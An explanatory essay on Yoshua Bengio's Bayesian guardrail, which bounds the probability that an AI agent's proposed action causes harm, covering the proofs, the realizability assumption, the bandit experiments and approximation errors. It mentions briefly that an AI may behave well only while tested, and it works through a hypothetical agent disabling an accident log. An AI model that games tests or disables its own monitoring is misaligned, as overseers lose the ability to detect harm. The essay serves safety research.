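# Can approximate Bayesian inference over theories give conservative upper bounds on AI harm?

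## What is the proposal, and why consult many theories instead of one?

The Bayesian guardrail is a proposed safety mechanism for artificial intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has developed it with several groups of co-authors since 2023. When an AI system proposes an action, such as sending a message or running a piece of code, a second system estimates the probability that the action will cause harm before it takes effect. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, written C, the guardrail rejects the action. To make the estimate, the second system considers many rival theories of how the world works and weights them by the evidence. In the most cautious version, it uses the highest probability of harm given by any plausible theory.

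The proposal is needed because nobody knows the true probability that a given AI action will do harm. Developers currently test their systems for bad behavior before release, which Bengio called "spot checks" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (August 2024). A failed test reveals a problem, but passing proves little because real use may differ from the test conditions, attackers may think of inputs that the testers did not, and an AI may recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are far too many possible pairs of query and answer to test them all. It suggests judging each action in its particular situation, at the moment the system proposes it, which is a much smaller question than whether the AI is safe in general. Human reviewers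 could not keep up with so many judgments, so a machine has to make them, and it does not know the true probability of harm either.

### Theories and evidence

Suppose someone comes home from two weeks away and finds the oven clock blinking, which means the power has failed and come back. Whether the chicken in the freezer is safe to eat depends on how long the outage lasted. One theory is that it lasted a few minutes, and another is that it lasted two days. Here, a *theory* is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, which also gives a probability of harm for each possible action. The *true theory* is the one that generates the observations. The *harm event*, written H, equals 1 if the person eats the chicken and falls ill, and 0 otherwise.

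Suppose nine outages in ten in this neighborhood are short. Before any further evidence, then, the short outage gets a probability of 0.9 and the long one 0.1. These are the *prior* probabilities. Now the person looks into the freezer and finds that the ice cubes have fused into a slab. That happens nine times in ten after a long outage, and one time in ten without one, because old ice cubes sometimes stick together anyway. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability the theory gave to what turned up:

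P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the short outage and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the long one. Rescaled to add up to one, they give each theory a *posterior* probability of one half, whereas the short outage was nine times as likely as the long one before we considered the slab of ice.

Suppose the chicken makes people ill 2% of the time after a short outage and 40% of the time after a long one. The *posterior average* weights each theory's prediction by its posterior and sums the results: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. A more cautious person uses the worse prediction of the two plausible theories, 40%. With a threshold of 10%, someone following either rule would throw the chicken out. Someone who assumed the outage was short would put the risk at 2% and eat the chicken, but if the outage was long, that estimate is twenty times too low.

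### The committee of advisers

The two careful rules can also disagree. Bengio and colleagues explain why by imagining a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Someone proposes an action and asks each member how likely it is to end in harm.

Suppose a committee has ten members. Nine put the probability of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 10% allows the action. If one of the nine is right, the true probability is 1%, which is within the threshold. If the tenth is right, the true probability is 60%, and the guardrail has allowed an action it should have blocked. Using the highest estimate instead of the average prevents this error. If any member is right, the highest estimate is at least as high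 as that member's, so it cannot understate the true probability, and we don't need to know which member is right. If no member is right, the highest estimate may be too low, and nothing in the procedure will reveal it.

Theories differ in credibility, and a rule that blocked an action whenever any theory predicted harm would block everything. In the kitchen, a third theory might be that a neighbor broke in and poisoned the chicken. It predicts illness with near certainty, but its prior is minute and no evidence in the kitchen raises its probability. A person who acted on such theories would refuse every meal. The rule therefore needs a test strict enough to exclude the poisoning theory and loose enough to admit the true theory, whichever that is. Bengio and colleagues define one using a number α between 0 and 1. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep each theory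 whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The theories that pass form the *plausible set*, and the highest probability of harm that any of them gives is the *cautious bound*. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, with high probability the true theory stays in the set and the bound therefore holds.

### Why one explanation is not enough

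Bengio wants to consult many theories because he sees a problem with how developers train current AI systems. Maximum likelihood training, the usual first stage for a language model, adjusts a neural network until it gives the training data as high a probability as possible. Reinforcement learning adjusts it until its outputs earn as much reward as possible. Both methods search for a network that does well, but neither objective requires checking whether a quite different network would do equally well. In February 2024, Bengio argued in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that such training is likely to pick one explanation of the data implicitly and ignore most of the others, so the resulting AI can be "confidently wrong" in a case that matters.

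More data of the same kind does not always help to identify the right theory. Hospital records might show that patients on a certain drug die more often than other patients. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may reserve it for the sickest people, and the records do not include how sick anyone was. A million more such records would fit both explanations, yet the two give completely different predictions of what will happen if an AI recommends the drug to someone with a mild illness. Bengio makes the general point that even unlimited observation can leave several causal theories consistent with the data when nobody has run the experiments that would distinguish them. This matters for a guardrail because it has to judge actions, and such theories disagree about what actions will cause.

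This argument shows what the training objective permits, but how often large networks actually commit to a single explanation is an empirical question. The argument also supports only part of the proposal. A system that kept both accounts of the drug and averaged them would already avoid the overconfidence. Using the plausible theory that assigns the highest probability to harm, instead of the average, requires the committee argument as well.

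### How the proposal developed

Bengio and his co-authors have alternated between those two rules. In *AI Scientists* (May 2023), Bengio imagined an AI modeled on a theoretical scientist who reads everything, proposes theories and never acts. Its theories could be used to make other systems safe by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by posterior probability, and rejecting any action whose probability of major harm exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by humans.

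The February 2024 post replaced the average with a stricter rule, under which the AI should not take an action if any plausible theory predicts that the action causes major harm. Bengio suggested writing theories as computer programs of any length, with a prior that halves for every extra bit, so that a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable. He argued that a space this large should contain the correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive. The post's formal test is a little milder than this rule. It rules out an action if any theory's posterior multiplied by its probability of harm exceeds the threshold, so a theory with a posterior of 5% that predicts harm with a probability of 60% scores 3%. The post also expressed the hope, which has driven the work since, that with more computing power the estimated bound should converge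 on the exact one and the system should become safer as it becomes more capable.

In the same year, David Dalrymple, a collaborator of Bengio's, and his co-authors gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a broader family of designs that aim for quantitative safety guarantees like those engineers already give for some safety-critical systems. Such a design has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines unacceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks the actions against the specification. Bengio and colleagues fit their own proposal into this framework, with the posterior over theories as the world model, the harm event H as the specification, and a verifier that compares an upper bound on the probability of harm with an acceptable level. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has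 since given the wider program some official standing by including "guaranteed safety by design" in its research agenda, though it acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to build.

The word "guaranteed" can be misleading. In the strictest version of the idea, which Bengio credits to Dalrymple, a neural network would construct a mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts harm above the threshold. The August 2024 paper, which appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, has a more modest goal. Matt MacDermott, one of its authors, described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety, in a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the paper's theorems would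 supply some of its steps.

By February 2025 the guardrail had become one part of a larger plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design of the *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It has three proposed uses: helping human scientists, helping researchers work out how to build even more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. As a guardrail, it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find ways around it. The paper returns to the posterior average as the main quantity the Scientist AI reports, but also proposes that it raise a warning when an action looks harmful under any reasonable reading of the safety rules.

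LawZero (2025), a Montréal nonprofit founded by Bengio, announced its launch on June 3, 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported that it had more than 15 researchers and $30 million in initial backing from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organization of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described the guardrail as a check on whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm: "If so, reject that action."

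### What counts as harm

The harms that worry Bengio are harder to recognize than falling ill from bad chicken, and someone has to define H for the guardrail. Bengio would state the harm in ordinary language rather than have people label thousands of examples as harmful or harmless, because a network can too easily fit the examples without learning the idea behind them. The text could come from a democratic process or be a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The AI would consider every plausible reading of it in light of everything else people have written.

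Ambiguity then becomes one more thing to be uncertain about. In the simplest setting that Bengio and colleagues work through, the probability of harm from taking action a in state s is a sum over the states s′ that might come next:

P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H = 1 | s′)

The first factor concerns what will happen, and the second whether it would count as harm. Theories can differ on either. Two theories may agree that a message will badly frighten its recipient but disagree on whether that is an injury. If both are plausible, the cautious rule blocks the message. The guardrail in the 2025 Scientist AI paper follows the same logic. It collects the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is too high.

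In a sharper case from the 2024 paper, the data cannot settle what harm means. Suppose a factory keeps an accident log. On one theory, H = 1 when a worker gets hurt, and on another, H = 1 when the log shows that a worker got hurt. While the log works, the two theories predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of evidence can distinguish them. They disagree about an action that disables the log. Once the log has failed, the evidence begins to favor the wrong theory, because the observations now come from a broken record. Averaging over the theories gives no protection here if the prior favors the theory based on the log. The cautious rule does better because, as Bengio and colleagues show, for small enough α the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the log fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then stop the first attempt, before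 the evidence becomes misleading.

If no theory in the set interprets the rule as people meant it, the guardrail bounds the probability of something else. Bengio and colleagues list how to turn a sentence into a variable with probabilities attached as an open problem. They suggest that an AI could learn a distribution over formal interpretations, but they leave building this to later work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works directly with statements in natural language, but it is still an assumption that the system will keep their ambiguity as uncertainty.

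MacDermott expected readers of his forum post to object that conservative rules are easy to write down once one has a Bayesian oracle, a system that returns the right posterior on request, and that obtaining the oracle is the hard part. He agreed, and thought Bengio probably would too. This leaves two separate questions. The first is whether the bound is valid, meaning that, given an exact posterior, the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory is at least as high as the true probability. The second is whether anyone can compute the bound when there are too many theories to list and a neural network has to estimate which of them are plausible.

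## What has been proved, and what does the proof assume?

Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 that, if the guardrail has an exact posterior, a suitably cautious theory gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm. They gave one result for independent data and another for data of any kind. Both assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. Statisticians call this assumption *realizability*, and it is the hardest part of the argument to defend.

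### Independent data

Observations are independent and identically distributed when they all come from the same distribution and none affects the others, like repeated tosses of one coin. Suppose the theories can be numbered one by one and no two give identical probabilities to all observations. Then, with probability 1, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as such observations accumulate. This follows from a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob.

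From some point on, then, the true theory has a higher posterior than any rival. The guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it gives, pick the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's probability of harm as the upper bound. If it picks the true theory, the bound is exact. If it picks a rival, the bound is higher than the true probability of harm, because the rival has a lower posterior than the true theory but at least as large a product.

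The theorem does not specify when that point comes. The timing depends on the theories and on which data happen to be observed, and the guardrail cannot check whether the point has passed. The assumption that observations are independent is also unrealistic, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent's actions change what it observes next.

### Data of any kind

Without independence, the posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1. It can also fall, because improbable observations sometimes occur, but the second proof shows that it is unlikely ever to fall very far.

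Suppose a coin is fair, and we consider two theories, one that it is fair and one that it lands heads 90% of the time. Each has a prior of one half. If the first toss is heads, the posterior of the true theory falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36. If it is tails, the posterior rises to 0.83. W is 1 divided by this posterior, so it starts at 2 and moves to 2.8 after heads or 1.2 after tails. Because the coin is fair, heads and tails are equally likely, and the average value of W after the toss is still 2.

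Something similar happens with any set of theories. Let p be the current posterior of the true theory, q(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average of all the theories' probabilities for z, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule turns p into p × q(z) / m(z), so W becomes m(z) / (p × q(z)). Since the true theory generates the data, z occurs with probability q(z). When we average over the possible observations, q(z) cancels:

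Σ q(z) × m(z) / (p × q(z)) = Σ m(z) / p ≤ 1 / p

So W never increases on average, whatever has happened so far, which makes it a *supermartingale*. The argument does not need independence, because q and m can depend on the whole history.

A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. Otherwise, playing until reaching $20 and then stopping would make money on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, applies the same reasoning to W. The chance that W ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

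If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior is always above α. In that case, because the combined posterior in the test for the plausible set is at most 1, the true theory is always in that set, and the cautious bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

This guarantee covers all times at once. If δ is 0.05, the chance that the true theory ever drops out is at most 5% in total, not per decision. The guarantee also covers all actions at once, so an agent gains nothing by searching thousands of actions for one whose risk the guardrail happens to underestimate.

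Bengio and colleagues also show that the limit on how far the true theory's posterior can fall is essentially the best possible. In their example, the true theory gives the first observation a probability of δ, a rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs and the true theory's prior is small, its posterior drops to about δ times that prior and stays there.

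### An example with four theories

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete an old folder from a company's server. The guardrail has monitored the server for some weeks and considers four theories about the folder.

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rarely used | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Needed for payroll | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.30 | 0.0051 |
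| Only copy of customer records | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.0027 |

The last column adds up to the posterior average, 0.0103, or about 1%. With a threshold C of 0.05, a guardrail that uses this average lets the agent delete the folder.

For the cautious bound, let δ be 0.05. The smallest prior is 0.1, so α must be below 0.005 to cover every theory; let it be 0.004. A theory must then have a posterior of about 0.004 to stay in the set. The payroll theory has 0.017 and stays, while the customer-records theory drops out because it has 0.003. The highest probability of harm left in the set is 0.30, so the cautious guardrail blocks the deletion.

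If the folder does hold the only copy of the customer records, the true probability of harm is 0.90 and the bound has failed. It failed because the posterior of that theory fell below 0.005, which the theorem allows at most 5% of the time when the theory is true. Someone who trusted the priors would put the chance of failure in this case at only 0.3%, the posterior of the excluded theory. The 5% limit holds whichever of the four theories is true.

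Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no plausible set. This bound is the largest product in the last column divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. We don't know which theory is true, so we have to use the smallest prior, which gives 0.0051 / 0.005 = 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless here.

### What a small α costs

How small α has to be depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed the plausible set for an AI that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the correct model, and they acknowledge that developers will have to estimate that prior.

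α could be extremely small. Bengio's prior over computer programs halves with each extra bit of length, so a true theory of 100 bits has a prior probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. A false theory of the same length stays in the plausible set until its posterior falls below roughly that level, which takes about 104 bits of evidence. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favor of the true theory.

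How long it takes to exclude a false theory depends on how much its predictions differ from those of the true one. If a coin is fair and the false theory is that it lands heads 90% of the time, about 140 tosses are enough on average. If the false theory is that it lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 360,000. Simpler false theories take longer to exclude. A false theory of 50 bits starts with a 50-bit advantage over a true theory of 100 bits, so excluding it takes about 154 bits of evidence. A theory of 100 bits is also very short, equivalent to about a dozen characters of text. If the true theory is a one-kilobyte program, α has to be below about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁴.

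Until the evidence arrives, any of these theories can block an action by assigning it a high probability of harm. A very small α therefore protects the guarantee, but the guardrail may then refuse nearly every action.

This is less of a problem when the AI can ask for help. In a toy example, Cohen and colleagues had an imitator choose restaurants for the fussy clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million models of the human agent, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. When the plausible models disagreed, it was more likely to hand the choice back to the human. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it did so about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. But every model in this example predicted choices that the imitator could observe, while a guardrail also has to deal with theories that no observation can test.

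### Theories that the data cannot separate

As long as the factory's accident log works, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" assign the same probability to each observation. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their posteriors by the same factor at each update, and the ratio between them stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

Suppose the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" have priors of 0.001 and 0.999, and the agent proposes to disable the log. The probability of harm is then 95% under the first theory and 1% under the second. The rule for independent data compares 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095 with 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, selects "harm was recorded", and gives a bound of 1%. More data will never correct this, because the two theories agree on all observations. The theorem excludes such theories, so it remains true but gives no protection here. The result for data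 of any kind allows them. With any α up to 0.001, both theories stay in the plausible set and the cautious bound is 95%.

This protection ends when the log fails, because the theory "harm occurred" then no longer generates the observations, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The guardrail can also block a harmless action forever. This happens if the plausible set keeps a theory that consists of the true theory plus a clause under which the action does terrible damage without leaving a trace. No observation counts against this theory, and its only disadvantage is its extra length. If α is about 2⁻¹⁰⁴, it can therefore stay in the plausible set forever with a clause of up to about 104 bits.

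Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and note that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm no matter how much data there is. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behavior. This would help if the theories treat the mentor's choices as evidence about what is safe, since observing the action alone cannot rule out harm that leaves no trace.

### Is the true theory on the list?

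All of this assumes realizability. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that such assumptions are often unrealistic for agents in the physical world. The world is computationally far more complex than the agent, so any family of theories that included an exact description of physical law would be too large to work with. Their argument is about learning algorithms in general, but it also applies to the guardrail. The guardrail's true theory must give exactly the right probabilities for everything the guardrail observes, even though it doesn't have to describe every atom. In an open world, those probabilities depend on physics, people and other machines.

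*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note, applies the objection to the 2024 theorems. Certifying realizability would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is at stake. The note argues that this is the original safety problem again, because we would already need to know what the guarantee was supposed to tell us.

The objection is strong against anyone who claims to have certified realizability. But realizability can hold without being certified, and developers can make it more likely by widening the list of theories. Bengio's list, for example, includes all computer programs, so any world that some program describes exactly has a prior above zero.

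Programs also meet the requirement that the set of theories be *countable*, meaning that the theories can be numbered one by one. The proof can fail for uncountable sets. For example, if a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero. Then δ times the prior is also zero, and no positive α is small enough. Other theorems show that the posterior can still concentrate around the true value in well-behaved cases, but the 2024 harm bounds do not cover those cases.

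Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 Scientist AI paper that the choice of language for the programs is important. A theory that is short in one language may be 100 bits longer in another, which divides its prior by about 10³⁰. Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing a language.

Even a hypothesis class containing all programs may leave out the true world if that world contains another reasoner of the same kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains this for AIXI, an idealized agent that does Bayesian inference over an extremely broad class of computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable in the required sense, so a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a related difficulty called the *grain of truth problem*. Suppose Alice and Bob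 play a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it, so if both play such strategies, at least one of them may face an opponent they had ruled out.

A real AI agent runs on a finite computer, so some program describes it, and an ideal guardrail with unlimited computing power could include that program. A real guardrail can evaluate only the theories it has the resources to run. Bengio wants the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, but it would still have to model a system of similar power, along with the rest of the world. This seems to me the most serious version of the objection, because more data would not help.

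### When the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can go wrong. The coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 75% of the time and that it lands heads 25% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favor of the 75% theory, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten for heads or tails is ordinary and puts the odds at nearly 60,000 to 1 in favor of a false theory. Later the lead reverses and the posterior favors the other theory just as strongly, and this alternation never ends. With α at 0.004, a lead of six is enough to remove one of the theories from the plausible set.

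For independent data, Bengio and colleagues suggest replacing the true theory with the nearest available theories, meaning those with the lowest *relative entropy*. A theory's relative entropy is the average evidence per observation against it when compared with the truth. In the coin example, both theories are equally near, and the posterior keeps moving between them. Usually one theory is nearer, and the posterior may settle on it.

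But the nearest theory overall can be badly wrong about harm. Suppose each observation includes a toss of a fair coin and a one in a million chance of disaster. One theory is right about the coin but puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Another is right about the disaster but gives heads a 51% chance. The mistake about the disaster adds only about 0.000009 bits per observation to the first theory's expected log loss, because disasters are so rare. The mistake about the coin adds about 0.0003 bits to the second's, over thirty times as much. So the posterior favors the theory that underestimates the chance of disaster a thousandfold. If α is 0.004, the theory that is right about the disaster typically leaves the plausible set after about 28,000 observations, most likely before the first disaster.

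Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe fitting a bell curve to data from a different distribution. The posterior settles on the curve with the right mean and standard deviation, but that curve can still understate the probability of a result at least six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. They call this comparison "almost perversely extreme", since a moderate amount of data would expose such a poor fit. It would be much harder to detect a distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails, which is where catastrophes happen.

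They also prove that a tiny change to a model can completely change its conclusions. In one illustration, two models differ only in a very narrow gap around the single observed value, yet one puts the average of the unknown distribution at one half and the other puts it close to 1. The result applies to continuous quantities measured very precisely, while Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. The worst models in the proof are also tailored to the data, so a developer is unlikely to pick one by accident. Still, the result means that a theory can be very close to the truth by a standard measure and lead to a very different posterior.

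The posterior also does not always settle on the theory nearest the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which about half the points lay exactly at zero and the rest were scattered around a flat line. Their models assumed the same scatter everywhere. The flat line was the nearest model and had a substantial prior, but as the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves, which predicted badly. When the scatter was the same everywhere, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

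To fix this, Grünwald and van Ommen give the data less weight by raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below 1. In one experiment their method chose a power of about 0.4, and the predictions became much better. In a guardrail, this would also keep rival theories plausible for longer, but the 2024 proof covers only the ordinary posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen say that more research is needed on whether the failure occurs with real data. Their models also have continuous parameters, so they fall outside the 2024 paper's countable setting. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that even the exact posterior can be mistaken when the theories or the prior are wrong.

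### Partial theories

Another option is to drop the requirement that theories be complete, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem in the 2024 paper. People considering a risky decision imagine what might go wrong without modeling the whole world. If a bound could rest on such partial explanations, the prior would no longer have to include a theory that is correct about everything.

Appel and Kosoy developed a version of this for learning agents. In their framework, a model gives each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it counts as true if the actual distribution is always in the set. In their example of a household robot, ordinary probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the people in the house are less predictable, so the model only limits the range of what they might do. The robot judges each action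 by the worst case within that range. Realizability becomes a much weaker assumption, because a model doesn't have to give exact probabilities for whatever is hard to predict, but at least one model still has to be true in this looser sense.

The computations are difficult. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the limits are linear equations, but proved that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for them exists unless P = NP. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working infra-Bayesian agent, but only for small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It did better in the worst case than the standard agents they compared it with.

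Appel and Kosoy, like Kosoy and Pathak, limit *regret* rather than the probability of harm. Regret is the total reward an agent loses over many rounds compared with what the best worst-case strategy would secure. An agent can have low regret over a million rounds and still make a few terrible choices while it learns. A guardrail for catastrophic harm has to prevent the first terrible choice, so it would need a new theorem that uses partial theories to bound the probability of harm from each action.

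## What happens when the posterior has to be approximated?

A computer can calculate an exact posterior only when the list of theories is short. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on such a list, using a simulated slot machine they call the "exploding bandit". Their results therefore show how the guardrails behave without the additional errors that approximation introduces.

### The exploding bandit

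The machine has ten levers, each with ten visible features that are either active or inactive. A hidden list specifies which features add to the reward. A lever's average reward is the number of its active features that appear on the list, and actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. The agent updates its posterior after every pull and tends to choose levers that it expects to give higher rewards.

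If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise an episode lasts up to 25 pulls. The limit is roughly the average reward expected from the best of the ten levers, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. Pulling a lever whose average reward equals the limit causes an explosion half the time.

Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One used the cautious bound, one the rule for independent data, and one the posterior average. The fourth used the true probability of an explosion, which a real guardrail would not have. An episode ended if the guardrail rejected all ten levers.

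The results for the cautious bound depended heavily on α. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious bound performed much like the posterior average, sometimes a little better on both reward and explosions and sometimes a little worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious bound to the simpler average.

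The theorem also gives a useful guarantee only at the cautious end of this range. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the bound is guaranteed to hold with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. This minimum falls to zero when α rises to 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee requires an α of about 0.00005.

With larger values of α, the bound held far more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mainly for the less dangerous levers. When a lever's true probability of explosion was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that probability.

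Even the guardrail that was given the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold C was 0.1. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, so limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk over many actions. Keeping the total below 5% would require a C of about 0.002 for 25 pulls, and about one in 20 million for an agent that takes a million actions.

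### Too many theories to list

A computer only has to add 1,024 products of prior and likelihood to rescale the posteriors in the bandit. But each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of possible theories. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years. If a theory involves hidden causes, even computing its likelihood may require a sum over all possible combinations of those causes.

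Comparing two theories is much easier, because the total cancels out. *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a standard method for sampling from a posterior, relies on this. It starts with one theory, proposes a small change and compares the two products. If the new product is higher, the method moves to the new theory. If the new product is a tenth as high, it moves with a probability of one tenth. Over a long enough run, the share of time it spends on each theory approaches that theory's posterior.

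The sampler may have to run for an extremely long time. Two good theories can differ in many details, while every theory that combines details from both fits the data terribly. If these mixtures are a billion times less probable than either good theory, the sampler may need roughly a billion attempts to move from one to the other. Until then, its samples give no sign that the other theory exists.

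Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. In one common version, developers draw a theory from the prior, simulate data from it and train a neural network to recover the theory from the data. After millions of these examples, the network can estimate a posterior for new data almost instantly. Bengio proposes to train a network that generates theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. For any theory that comes up in training, developers can multiply its prior by its likelihood and adjust the network if the probability it gives the theory isn't proportional to the result. By February 2024, he and his collaborators had done this for causal graphs on a small scale.

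Bengio prefers training a neural network to using Monte Carlo sampling alone because a network can exploit regularities among theories and generalize to theories absent from its training. In his August 2024 post, he wrote that the convergence he hopes for requires more computing power but not more data. This is a reason to expect improvement, but a developer cannot use it to determine how far a particular network still is from the exact answer.

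### The search for a worrying theory

The cautious bound depends on a single theory, which even a perfect sampler could miss. When the agent proposed to delete an old folder, the payroll theory set the bound with a posterior of 0.017. A guardrail that drew 100 theories from the exact posterior would miss this one 18% of the time. If α is 2⁻¹⁰⁴, as it might be for a prior over programs, the guardrail would need about 10³¹ draws, on average, to draw a given theory at the edge of the plausible set once.

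The guardrail therefore has to search for theories that predict harm. Bengio suggests sampling theories on the assumption that the action has caused harm, which weights each theory by its posterior times the probability of harm it predicts. In the folder example, this increases the payroll theory's share of the samples from 1.7% to about 50%. Bengio and colleagues also suggest sampling at a low "temperature", which means raising these weights to a power above 1 so that the theories with the largest weights get a larger share of the samples. Squaring the weights increases the payroll theory's share to 71%.

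This search favors theories with a large product, but the cautious bound requires the highest probability of harm among all plausible theories. Whether a theory is plausible depends on the posteriors of the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone.

An incomplete search can also underestimate the cautious bound, which is the dangerous direction of error. Each plausible theory it finds shows that the bound is at least as high as the risk under that theory, but a guardrail requires evidence that the bound is no higher than C. Bengio hopes for search methods so good that finding nothing would be reassuring. A *branch-and-bound* proof would be stronger. It divides the theories into groups, proves a ceiling on the risk in each group and splits any group whose ceiling is too high. This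 would give an upper bound, but it would require finding ceilings that hold for enormous numbers of theories at once.

### Three kinds of error

In February 2024, Bengio distinguished three errors that a network can make when it approximates the posterior. A *missing mode* is a theory that the network gives almost no probability, although its exact posterior is substantial. A *spurious mode* is a theory to which the network assigns a substantial probability, although its exact posterior is tiny. With *local inaccuracy*, the network has the right theories but gets their probabilities slightly wrong.

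The folder example illustrates the effects the first two can have. The last column shows what happens if we add a false theory, that someone has already backed up the folder, and the network gives it 80% of the probability.

| Theory | Probability of harm | Exact posterior | Payroll theory missing | False theory added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.916 | 0.18 |
| Rarely used | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.081 | 0.016 |
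| Needed for payroll | 0.30 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.0034 |
| Only copy of customer records | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| Already backed up (false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| **Cautious bound (α = 0.004)** | | **0.30** | **0.02** | **0.02** |

When the payroll theory is missing, the cautious bound falls from 0.30 to 0.02, so the guardrail allows the deletion with C at 0.05. If payroll needs the folder, the true risk is six times the threshold. Yet the network has misplaced only 1.7% of the total probability, which is a good approximation by most measures of average error. When α is 2⁻¹⁰⁴, losing a theory at the edge of the plausible set changes the posterior by about one part in 10³¹, which is too small to detect with any practical measure of average error.

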